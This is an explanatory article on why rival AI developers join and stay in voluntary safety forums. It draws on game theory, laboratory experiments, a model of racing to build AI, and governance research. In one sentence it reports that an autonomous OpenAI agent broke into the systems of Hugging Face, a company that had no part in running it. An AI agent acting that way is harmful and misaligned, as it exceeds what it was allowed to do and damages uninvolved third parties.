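# How voluntary AI safety forums keep competing members taking part

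## What voluntary AI safety forums are and who takes part

A voluntary AI safety forum is a standing body in which organizations meet to work on the safety of AI systems, and which any member is free to leave. Members compare security practices, agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, warn one another about new kinds of attack, and draft guidance that may later become a standard. A forum is multi-stakeholder when its members come from at least two of three groups, which are firms, government bodies, and civil society groups (including charities, advocacy organizations and universities). Several of the best-known forums are multi-stakeholder, though the Frontier Model Forum, which has the most powerful members, is not.

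The members whose participation matters most are the frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete for customers, researchers and capital, and a voluntary forum cannot make them attend or pay. An account of such forums therefore has to explain why these firms attend at all and why they would still attend years later.

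### The free-rider problem

Much safety work is useful to people who did not contribute to it. Once one laboratory publishes a method for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its rivals can use it right away. Free riding means benefiting from a joint effort like this without contributing one's share.

A made-up example shows why a firm might be tempted not to contribute. Six developers each decide whether to spend 10 on safety research, and each contribution is worth 4 to every developer, including the one that makes it. If all six pay, each spends 10, receives 24 and comes out 14 ahead. If one firm quietly pays nothing while the other five pay, it comes out 20 ahead. Whatever the others do, a firm that pays 10 gets only 4 back from its own contribution, so it does better by holding back. But if all six hold back, each gains nothing instead of 14.

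Rivalry makes this worse. The firms in the example care only about their own totals, but a developer racing another one also gains when its rival's engineers spend a month on safety tests and its own do not. Some safety work, though, such as protecting its models from theft, benefits a developer enough that it would do it without a forum.

One solution is to withhold the results from firms that don't pay. Economists call a benefit a club good if many can use it at once but its holders can deny it to outsiders. If the research in the example were a club good, a firm that paid nothing would get nothing, so its choice would be between 14 and zero. Forums can make some of their output a club good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025, and a warning about a new attack is a club good as long as only the firms that signed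 have it. But the list also shows 18 issue briefs by the end of July 2026, which anyone can read for free, including staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI in July 2026 as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum.

A forum can limit a document to its members more easily than it can limit the effects of safety work. Whatever the membership rules, firms outside the forum bear some of the harm when its members fail and get some of the benefit when they succeed. In July 2026, an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for others and had no part in running the agent. Days later, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools, as Raj reported in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with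 Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. Its 37 founding members included Hugging Face and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What each group brings, wants and fears

Firms provide the models, the people who understand them and, in the Frontier Model Forum's case, all the money. Part of what they want in return is predictability. TechCentral linked the industry's enthusiasm for a new standards body in July 2026 to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model a month earlier, which had shown that Washington could switch off a leading system overnight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed the body, also expected firms to join for the prestige, because being tested would signal that a laboratory matters. He was promoting his own proposal, so his view is better treated as a guess about firms' motives than as evidence of them.

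Firms fear having to follow rules written by their rivals, as well as paying for those rivals' safety. The Chinese-language account *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports this worry about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. Some people in the industry think it could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models. Firms also have to consider competition law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Rivals that agree on when to release their products come close to doing what that law is meant to prevent.

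Government bodies bring different assets. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists three for the institutes that several states have set up to study advanced AI: in-house technical expertise, a mandate to deal with other countries, and the power to convene the national AI community. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers when Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) surveyed them in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, so they needed firms to cooperate.

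AI safety institutes most need access to models before release. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), obtained it by agreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, those three companies signed up in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older deals, and the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Araujo and colleagues record a criticism that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The worry seems reasonable for any agency that depends on access a firm can withdraw, though Araujo and colleagues do not report a case where this happened.

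Civil society groups have no models or public authority, but they know about the people AI systems affect and will say things that a company's own staff may not. They want a say in decisions that firms and officials would otherwise make without them. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, which announced a policy steering committee in 2023, said that policymakers had too often left such voices out. The committee's 19 listed members include people from WITNESS, a human rights group, and the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, a civil liberties group in Argentina, as well as from Apple, IBM and Mastercard. The committee is advisory, and although its membership is broad, Microsoft is the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies with someone on it.

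Charities fear lending their good name to a forum that does not bind its members. In the report that 李 summarizes, an anonymous person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a related point, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about a risk by founding another organization. This is only one person's opinion, but it describes a real hazard for a charity deciding where to assign its few staff.

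### The main bodies

Partnership on AI is the oldest of the bodies described below. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as interim co-chairs. The founders were all companies, but they opened membership to others, and by 2019 it had more than 100 partners from industry, universities and civil society. It is still growing, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists 13 new partners and a new European steering committee. It covers responsible uses of AI generally, not only frontier safety. Partners attend meetings, sit on steering committees and help to write guidance. According to Partnership on AI's *Our Partners*, they are also supposed to apply that guidance in their own organisations.

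The Frontier Model Forum came seven years later and has a narrower purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The joint founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set out four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for applications to problems such as climate change and cancer. The forum has since dropped the fourth. The September 2026 version of its *Our mission* keeps standards, safety science and information sharing, and concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

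Observers disagreed from the first day about what kind of organization the Forum was. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it a trade organization and possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it sends comments to federal agencies and testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026. It therefore tries to inform policy, even if none of this is lobbying in the legal sense.

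NIST, the US government's agency for measurement and standards, set up the third body, a consortium of companies that make or use AI, academic and government researchers, and civil society organizations. It launched in February 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all firms, joined as a founding member and called multi-stakeholder processes vital to safe AI. The firms talk among themselves in the Forum and meet the other groups in the consortium.

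MLCommons is an engineering consortium of companies and universities that grew out of benchmarks for the speed of machine-learning hardware. It formed a working group on AI safety in 2023, and its safety product, AILuminate, tests AI systems for risks and reliability. MLCommons has also become a partner of Partnership on AI, so these bodies overlap as well as compete.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI did not yet exist when the reports about it appeared. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name and timetable are less certain because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026) repeated them in *Google, OpenAI,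 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but warned that her outlet had not verified the story.

| Body | Founded | Founders | Kinds of member | Funder | Who decides | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Companies, civil society groups, universities | Companies and foundations | Its board | None in founding it; officials join its policy events |
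| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Firms only; in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member fees | A board of member firms' representatives | None inside it; receives its comments and information |
| NIST consortium | 2024 | NIST | Companies, universities, civil society groups, government researchers | NIST, with public money | NIST | Founder and convener |
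| MLCommons' AI safety work | 2023 (MLCommons itself: 2020) | MLCommons | Companies, universities | Member fees | MLCommons' board | None in founding it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided in September 2026 | Not announced | Undecided in September 2026 | None planned, though the founders first wanted federal oversight |

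The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules restrict it to firms. In June 2025, its *Membership* page asked applicants for evidence that they could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. No advocacy group and hardly any university could provide this. Applicants also had to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling those risks, show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and commit to taking part and paying for at least three years. Firms may leave the Forum at will, so it is unclear how far it could hold a member to the three-year commitment.

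The membership criteria for firms have become broader. The 2023 announcement defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, a definition that, taken literally, no existing model can meet. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can qualify while trailing the leader by most of a year.

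Outsiders have a smaller role in the Frontier Model Forum than its founders first suggested. The founders promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, and said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. The Forum's current description of its governance lists an executive director and an operating board of member representatives, but no advisory board. Outsiders can still comment on drafts. For example, the Forum invited external experts to send views by 21 December 2026 on its framework for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It said it would review these views in consultation with its members, so the decision stays with the Forum and its members.

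### Forums and pledges

Forums differ from pledges, though news reports often treat them as the same sort of thing because the same companies appear in both. A pledge is a text that organizations sign once. Even an ambitious or important pledge does not by itself create meetings, staff, dues or an agenda. Tech Monitor noted in July 2023 that the Frontier Model Forum appeared a week after AI companies had made a voluntary agreement with President Biden at the White House. The agreement was a pledge, while the Forum has since hired a director, admitted two members, funded research and published for three years. A list of publications shows that a forum is active, but not that it has made anyone's models safer.

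A pledge can have a wider membership than most forums. One example is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. The signatories included the leaders of six states (among them Canada, France and Norway), ten companies (among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four non-profit organizations, according to NTV's Turkish-language report *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). They pledged to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to develop information sharing and early warning. But the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked teeth, as reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

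The difference between pledges and forums matters because only forums have the problem of continued participation. A signatory can ignore a pledge for years without resigning from anything, but a forum member must repeatedly decide whether to send good people, pay the fee and share what it knows, and other members can notice when it stops. A pledge can still become more like a forum. Companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord met officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

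### Which forums count as collaborative governance

Students of public administration have spent decades on a neighboring question, which is how government agencies and private groups with opposed interests manage to decide things together. Their usual term is collaborative governance. People use it loosely for almost any cooperation between the state and others, and Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, an article of 2007, narrowed it so that they could compare like with like. In their definition, one or more public agencies bring non-state parties directly into a collective decision, through a process that is "formal, consensus-oriented, and deliberative", in order to make or carry out public policy or to manage public programs or assets. They draw six criteria from this:

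1. A public agency or institution starts the forum.
2. Its participants include non-state actors.
3. Those participants take part in decisions, and the agency does more than consult them.
4. The forum has a formal organization and meets as a group.
5. It aims at consensus, even if it often fails to reach it.
6. Its subject is public policy or public management.

The third criterion excludes surveys and focus groups, because information flows only one way and the participants never deliberate with each other. An advisory committee counts only if its advice is closely tied to the eventual decision, and Ansell and Gash observe that in practice such committees are often far removed from it. The agency may make the final decision, as long as the other participants had a real part in reaching it.

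Four of the five bodies in the table fail the first criterion. Companies founded Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons is a private consortium, and the Standards Authority, as planned by its founders, has no government oversight. Including a variety of members is not enough to meet the criterion. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced new work on frontier AI standards in June 2026. That work is open to industry, government, academia and civil society and proceeds by consensus, but it runs through a private standards committee.

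The NIST consortium is the only one of the five that might fit the definition. It plainly meets the first, second and fourth criteria, and guidance on AI safety from a federal agency is close enough to public policy to satisfy the sixth. The third and fifth are doubtful, because NIST convened the members to help develop methods and standards but issues guidelines as its own and does not need the members' consensus. The consortium counts as collaborative governance if the criteria are read generously; otherwise it is an advisory body with a very large membership.

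This limits how far the theory applies to the others. Ansell and Gash built their model from 137 cases, most of them American and many of them disputes over natural resources such as watersheds. They had hoped to analyze the cases statistically but gave up because the original studies used different terms and left too much out. Their model is a careful generalization from case studies, and some of it should apply to companies meeting without a state, since participants anywhere need an incentive to come and a history of conflict makes trust harder to build. Other parts may not apply. In many of their cases, an agency is ready to decide alone if the talks collapse, so a party that walks out can expect a decision made without it. When a developer leaves the Frontier Model Forum, nobody there has the authority to decide for it, so it is free to act as it likes.

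## Why rival firms join and when it pays them to stay

Members of a voluntary forum can't control a developer that leaves, but they can stop helping it. Whether this threat keeps the developer in the forum depends on how much it would gain now by withholding its own help and how much the others' help would be worth to it later. Economists use a simple game to compare the two.

### The contribution game

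The earlier example of six developers is what economists call a public-goods game. In general, a forum has n members, and in each round every member decides whether to contribute, for instance by running some safety tests and sharing the results. A contribution costs the contributing member c and gives every member, including the contributor, a benefit of b. The group gains from a contribution when nb > c, but in a single round a member does better by not contributing if b < c.

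Most forums are supposed to last for years, though, so members can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody defects (fails to contribute), and nobody contributes after that. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. Let g be the competitive gain from defecting while rivals spend time on safety.

A firm that always contributes gets nb − c in every round, which is worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that defects gets (n − 1)b + g once, because it enjoys the others' contributions without paying for its own, and then nothing. Staying pays if

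(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b + g

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c − b + g)/((n − 1)b + g).

The numerator is the extra profit from defecting for one round. The firm saves c, loses the b from its own contribution and gains g. The denominator is everything the firm receives in that round.

With five firms, c = 10 and b = 4, each firm nets 10 in every round if all of them contribute. A defector with no competitive gain gets 16 once, so the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375. A firm has reason to stay if it values the next round at least that fraction as much as this one. If the competitive gain is 20, the defector gets 36 once and the threshold rises to 26/36, or about 0.72.

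This assumes the others notice straight away. If they take two rounds to notice, the defector collects 36 twice, and the condition becomes 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 36(1 + δ). The threshold is then the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85.

| Competitive gain (g) | Rounds until the others react | Lowest δ at which staying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.85 |
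| 20 | 3 | 0.90 |

A firm's δ depends on both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a firm discounts the future by 5 percent per round and sees a 15 percent chance that the forum will fold or the race will effectively be over by the next round. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.81. With g = 20, it stays if the others would notice a defection at once, but not if they would need two rounds. If the 15 percent chance rises to 30 percent, δ falls to 0.67 and the firm defects in both cases. A developer that expects a decisive breakthrough soon therefore has little reason to protect its standing in a forum.

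Shorter rounds help keep firms in the exchange. A firm with a δ of 0.66 over a year has a δ of about 0.9 over a quarter. If costs, benefits and the competitive gain all shrink in proportion, the threshold stays the same, so the same firm would defect from an annual exchange but stay in a quarterly one. This only works if the other members can tell within three months that a firm has stopped contributing.

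Nobody seems to have published measurements of b, g or δ for a frontier developer, so the thresholds show what makes a forum more or less fragile, but not how close any real forum is to breaking up.

### Unequal firms and milder punishments

The formula also assumes that the firms are equal, which they aren't. Suppose that each contribution is worth 8 to a large cloud company and 2.5 to a small developer, with no competitive gain for either. The large company's threshold is about 0.06 and the small developer's is 0.75. Because one defection ends all cooperation in this version of the game, the forum's stability depends on the member most tempted to defect. The competitive gain probably varies too, since a laboratory just behind the leader may gain more from a month's head start than one far behind.

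Ending all cooperation is also a drastic response to one defection. Each loyal member would lose 10 per round by doing so, so members would be tempted to forgive. If they instead stop contributing for one round and then resume, the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.6 when there is no competitive gain. With a competitive gain of 20, a suspension of one or even two rounds deters nobody, because defecting gains a member 26 in total and the suspension takes away at most 20.

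Alternatively, the others can expel the defector and carry on. This threat is more believable because the four remaining firms still come out 6 ahead in every round. But the expelled firm can go on racing while they spend money on safety, so it keeps its competitive gain permanently. The condition for staying becomes δ ≥ (c − b + g)/((n − 1)b). With a gain of 5, the threshold is 0.69. With a gain above 10, no amount of patience will keep the firm in, because it earns more outside, where it benefits from its rivals' caution, than it does as a member.

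### Why small groups do better

In his classic *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it, even if all of them would gain. In a large group, self-interested members don't contribute unless someone coerces them or offers a separate incentive only to those who do.

Small groups have a better chance of funding shared work, especially if one member has much more at stake than the others. Suppose a set of safety tests costs 30 and is worth 100 to an industry. A firm that receives 40 percent of the benefit will pay the whole bill, because it still comes out 10 ahead. If ten equal firms receive 10 each, none of them will pay alone. But even the large firm will do too little testing, because it stops when more tests would cost it more than it gains, even if they would be worth it for the industry. The smaller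 firms use the results for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, while denying that the word carried any moral judgment. The large firm could threaten to cut back unless the others pay, but cutting back would hurt it more than them, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2025, which makes it a small group in Olson's sense. He predicted that such a group would do some joint work without coercion, but less than its members would collectively like, and that the members with the most at stake would do most of it. Outsiders can't easily check whether the Forum fits this prediction, because Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how its members share information.

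In the contribution game, the effect of adding firms depends on whether they have to divide the benefit of each contribution. With no competitive gain, going from five firms to ten lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.17 if each contribution is still worth 4 to every member, because a defector then has more to lose. The larger forum therefore looks more stable, which seems to contradict Olson. If the ten firms instead have to divide the same total benefit of 20, each gets 2 and the threshold rises to 0.44.

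The assumption that one defection ends cooperation also becomes far-fetched as the group grows. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume, who argued that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbors can't because each hopes to leave the work to the others. Fifty AI companies would be unlikely to abandon a forum because one skipped a round, and each company would know this.

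### What a forum can keep for its members

A forum can provide Olson's separate incentive by shutting out non-members, which turns a public good into a club good. This affects the decision to join as well as the decision to stay. Suppose the five firms in the example all contribute and a sixth is thinking of joining. As before, the sixth firm would be 14 ahead if it joined, but 20 ahead if it stayed out and the forum published everything. If the forum published only half of its work, the firm would be only 10 ahead by staying out, so joining would be better. With these numbers, joining is worthwhile as long as the forum publishes less than 70 percent of its work. If staying out also brings a competitive gain of 5, the limit falls to 45 percent.

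In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan asked how large such a club should be. He observed that the benefit people get from a good depends on how many others share it. A new member of a golf club lowers everyone's dues but makes the course more crowded. The club is the best size when the saving from one more member equals the extra nuisance. For a pair of shoes, the best size is roughly one person. Buchanan concluded that "the all-inclusive club remains too small" for a purely public good, because a new member takes nothing from the others and may help to pay.

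Another firm can read a safety warning without using it up, but it might leak the warning, and it is one more rival that learns where the members are weak. The best group for sharing details of an unfixed vulnerability, or pooled data on attempts to copy members' models, could therefore be quite small, while a reliable safety test is probably best shared with everyone.

General safety research is hard to keep from non-members because researchers publish their work and change jobs, and anyone can use a method once they understand it. Members may not want to keep it to themselves either. An outsider without the method is more likely to cause an accident, and members would suffer some of the harm and probably some of the regulation that followed. A forum can reward members with early warnings and private technical discussions, but withholding basic safety knowledge to punish a defector would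 also put its own members at risk.

### What people do in the laboratory

The theory so far assumes calculating, self-interested players, but real people behave differently. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each period, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the ratio of benefit to cost was the same as in the five-firm example.

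The students played ten periods in which they could punish one another and ten in which they couldn't, and the order varied between groups. In the punishment periods, students saw what each member had contributed and could then assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. The punisher also paid, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten points against the same person.

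Some students stayed with the same three partners for all ten periods, while others met a new group each time. Everyone was anonymous and knew when the game would end. Purely selfish players should contribute nothing under any of these conditions. Nobody would pay to punish in the last period, so nobody would contribute in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the period before, and so on back to the start. The students did something else:

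| Groups | Could they punish? | Average contribution, all periods (of 20) | Average contribution, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New every period | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New every period | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last period with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens, while without it 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Students punished each other roughly in proportion to how much less they gave than the others. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two thirds of that period's earnings.

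*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline in contributions when there is no punishment to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. If enough people are like this, the average falls over time, so selfishness doesn't seem to be the only cause. A forum could decay in the same way, with each company sending staff who are slightly more junior every year, without any company ever deciding to defect.

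Students in the punishment periods also saw individual contributions, while the others saw only the group's total, so transparency alone could have raised contributions. Fehr and Gächter tested this in two extra sessions that revealed individual contributions but allowed no punishment, and the students contributed no more than before. A forum that publishes what each member has done may therefore gain little unless somebody reacts to it.

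There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to AI companies. Fehr and Gächter trace the punishment to anger at free riders, but a board of directors has to justify its spending on other grounds. The students could count tokens exactly, but a company can't easily tell whether a rival's safety report took a month's work or a week's. The students never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge, whereas the members of a six-firm forum could probably guess. No student gained a commercial advantage from another's contribution, as a rival company might. Companies that jointly punish a competitor may also breach competition law. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that people will pay to punish free riding they can see, and that this changes behavior, but weak evidence about how much six AI companies would contribute.

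### The racing model

The contribution game represents competition by a single number, g. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race itself. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

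A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or total safety if that number is above 1. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, which matters more to the team the more it dislikes its rivals. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more teams, so each team has less reason to be careful.

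Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

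The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of μ or e. Lower enmity helps a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and a forum might help with some of these. Information about capabilities makes matters worse, which is a problem for a forum because the results of tests for dangerous abilities also show rivals how advanced a model is. In the table, halving enmity more than makes up for full information (45 percent against 60 percent), but there is no evidence that a forum could reduce enmity by that much.

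The race in this model happens once and has a finish line. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, and no later round in which to punish a reckless team. A firm in this position would have a δ of zero, and if b < c, no forum could use the threat of future losses to keep it contributing.

### Changing the incentives

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that competition can push companies into a race to the bottom on safety, but argue that the incentives behind it can change. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they had an interest in industry cooperation looking feasible. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting the companies, because for most of the paper they assume that firms care only about profit, which they consider too pessimistic.

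Drug companies, like AI developers, hurry to market, but this hasn't caused a general collapse in drug safety. The most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. Being first may also not be worth much in AI, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If this advantage is large enough, firms have much less reason to race.

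In their own model, two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly or cut corners. They identify five things that make responsible development more attractive: confidence that the other company will also be responsible, a larger gain if both are, a smaller loss from being the only responsible company, a smaller gain from being the only one to cut corners, and a larger loss if both cut corners.

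A made-up example shows how these work together. Suppose each of two companies gets 10 if both are responsible, 16 if it alone cuts corners, −6 if it alone is responsible, and 0 if both cut corners. Trust doesn't help here, because a company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. If liability for accidents reduces the payoff for cutting corners alone from 16 to 8, a company does better by being responsible as long as it is more than 75 percent confident that its rival will be too. If shared safety research also reduces the loss from being responsible alone from 6 to 2, that threshold falls to 50 percent. And if both companies would also lose 4 by cutting corners together, perhaps because of a public backlash, each does better by being responsible whatever the other does.

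A forum can influence some of these numbers more than others. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, doing joint research, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high safety standards. Forums are fairly well placed to do the first two. They can encourage scrutiny, but they can't create legal liability or fine anyone. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2022) lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organization as the main kinds of solution, and a forum with no government role uses only the last. A regulator backs the industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be why that body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program.

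Askell and colleagues acknowledge several of their model's limits. Companies can be more or less careful, one may neglect safety without intending to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. They consider single-round examples too pessimistic, because repeated dealings allow companies to build trust and to retaliate, but say that very rapid progress in AI would make the situation more like a single round. In the contribution game, such progress would lower δ, and a forum has little control over how fast the technology moves.

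### Recent proposals for frontier developers

Newer work looks at how frontier developers in particular could cooperate. Felstead prefers direct cooperation between laboratories to working only through a body like the Frontier Model Forum, because he thinks two companies can make firmer commitments and exchange more technical detail. His examples include reporting accidents and near misses to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, and testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. He also worries that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may put companies off, which would add to c in the contribution game.

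In a pair, each company can quickly see whether the other has delivered, so a defector has less time to profit. But each has only one other contributor, so a contribution has to give each company a benefit worth more than half its cost, while in a forum of five, more than a fifth is enough. Pairs therefore seem best suited to work that greatly benefits both companies, such as finding flaws in each other's models.

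Felstead also expects cooperation to reduce hostility between laboratories, and cites the racing model in support. But the model only shows what would happen if hostility fell. Empirical evidence is needed to show whether joint projects make competing companies less hostile.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines what happens after prevention fails. Preparing for a serious AI accident benefits almost everyone, but the cost falls on the companies that slow down or keep people and equipment in reserve. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise promise gives them less room to maneuver against competitors and regulators. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped investing in prevention when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred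 to cooperate. AI developers also lack agreed thresholds.

Some developers' policies already resemble strategies in a repeated game. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without such safeguards. This might discourage a rival from doing so if it wants Anthropic to stay careful. It also means one careless company could lead a careful one to lower its standards, much as a single defection ends cooperation in the contribution game.

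Mengesha's remedy is a registry of response plans. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in a given emergency, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. A company with a good plan might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

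A bond would work in the contribution game too. With five firms and a competitive gain of 20, a bond of 10 that a defector forfeits at once lowers the threshold from 0.72 to 0.62. The registry is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how firms would respond to it. Someone would also have to hold the money and decide when a company had broken its promise. Mengesha proposes that a public authority run the registry, but most of today's forums have no such authority.

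## How meetings build or lose commitment

In the contribution game, every firm knows its costs and benefits before the first round, and nothing the players tell each other can change them. In a real forum, a year of meetings may change how much a company thinks it needs the other members and how far it thinks it can rely on them. Researchers in public administration and management have several models of how this happens.

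### How Ansell and Gash built their model

Ansell and Gash collected their 137 cases by searching English-language journals in fields from public health to international relations. Most were studies of a single attempt at collaboration in a single sector. When statistical coding failed, they switched to a method they call successive approximation. They drafted a model from a first batch of 32 studies, which included many of the most prominent theoretical works. They then drew batches of 30, 33 and 42 more at random and revised the model as they went. Toward the end they disagreed about how some parts of the model fit together, and they used the last batch to resolve the disagreement.

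The researchers drew cases at random, which gave them some protection against picking only those that suited their model. But they were still revising the model in the last batch, so they had no fresh cases left to test the final version. At least two studies also appear in more than one batch. The researchers kept the findings that came up often and dropped the rarer ones, so a condition that matters a great deal in a few forums could be missing.

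Most of the studies assessed whether people negotiated in good faith, reached consensus and liked the process. Few measured results, such as a cleaner river or a better school. Ansell and Gash therefore can't tell whether collaboration works better than leaving decisions to officials or fighting over them. This matters less for explaining why members stay, because people's satisfaction with a process probably predicts their attendance better than its results do. A bigger problem is that the model lists what helps or hurts collaboration without quantifying the effects, so it can't predict whether a forum with strong incentives and little trust will outlast one with weak incentives and high trust.

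### Conditions at the start

Participants arrive with unequal power, different reasons for coming and a shared past, and Ansell and Gash think all of these affect what follows.

If some participants lack the staff, expertise or time to take part properly, stronger ones can manipulate the process. Ontario's government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety through joint bodies, but firms could bypass these bodies through their informal access to senior officials. Ansell and Gash conclude that a forum with large imbalances between members needs a plan to strengthen the weaker ones.

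Incentives to take part depend partly on whether participants expect results worth the time. They weaken if participants suspect that their input is only advisory or ceremonial, or if they can get what they want alone or elsewhere, such as in court or from a friendly legislature. In Nevada, successful talks about a threatened tortoise began only after a court refused to cancel the tortoise's emergency listing as an endangered species, which closed off the legal route. In another case, rivals kept taking part because each feared losing out if it was absent, which one researcher called a "balance of terror".

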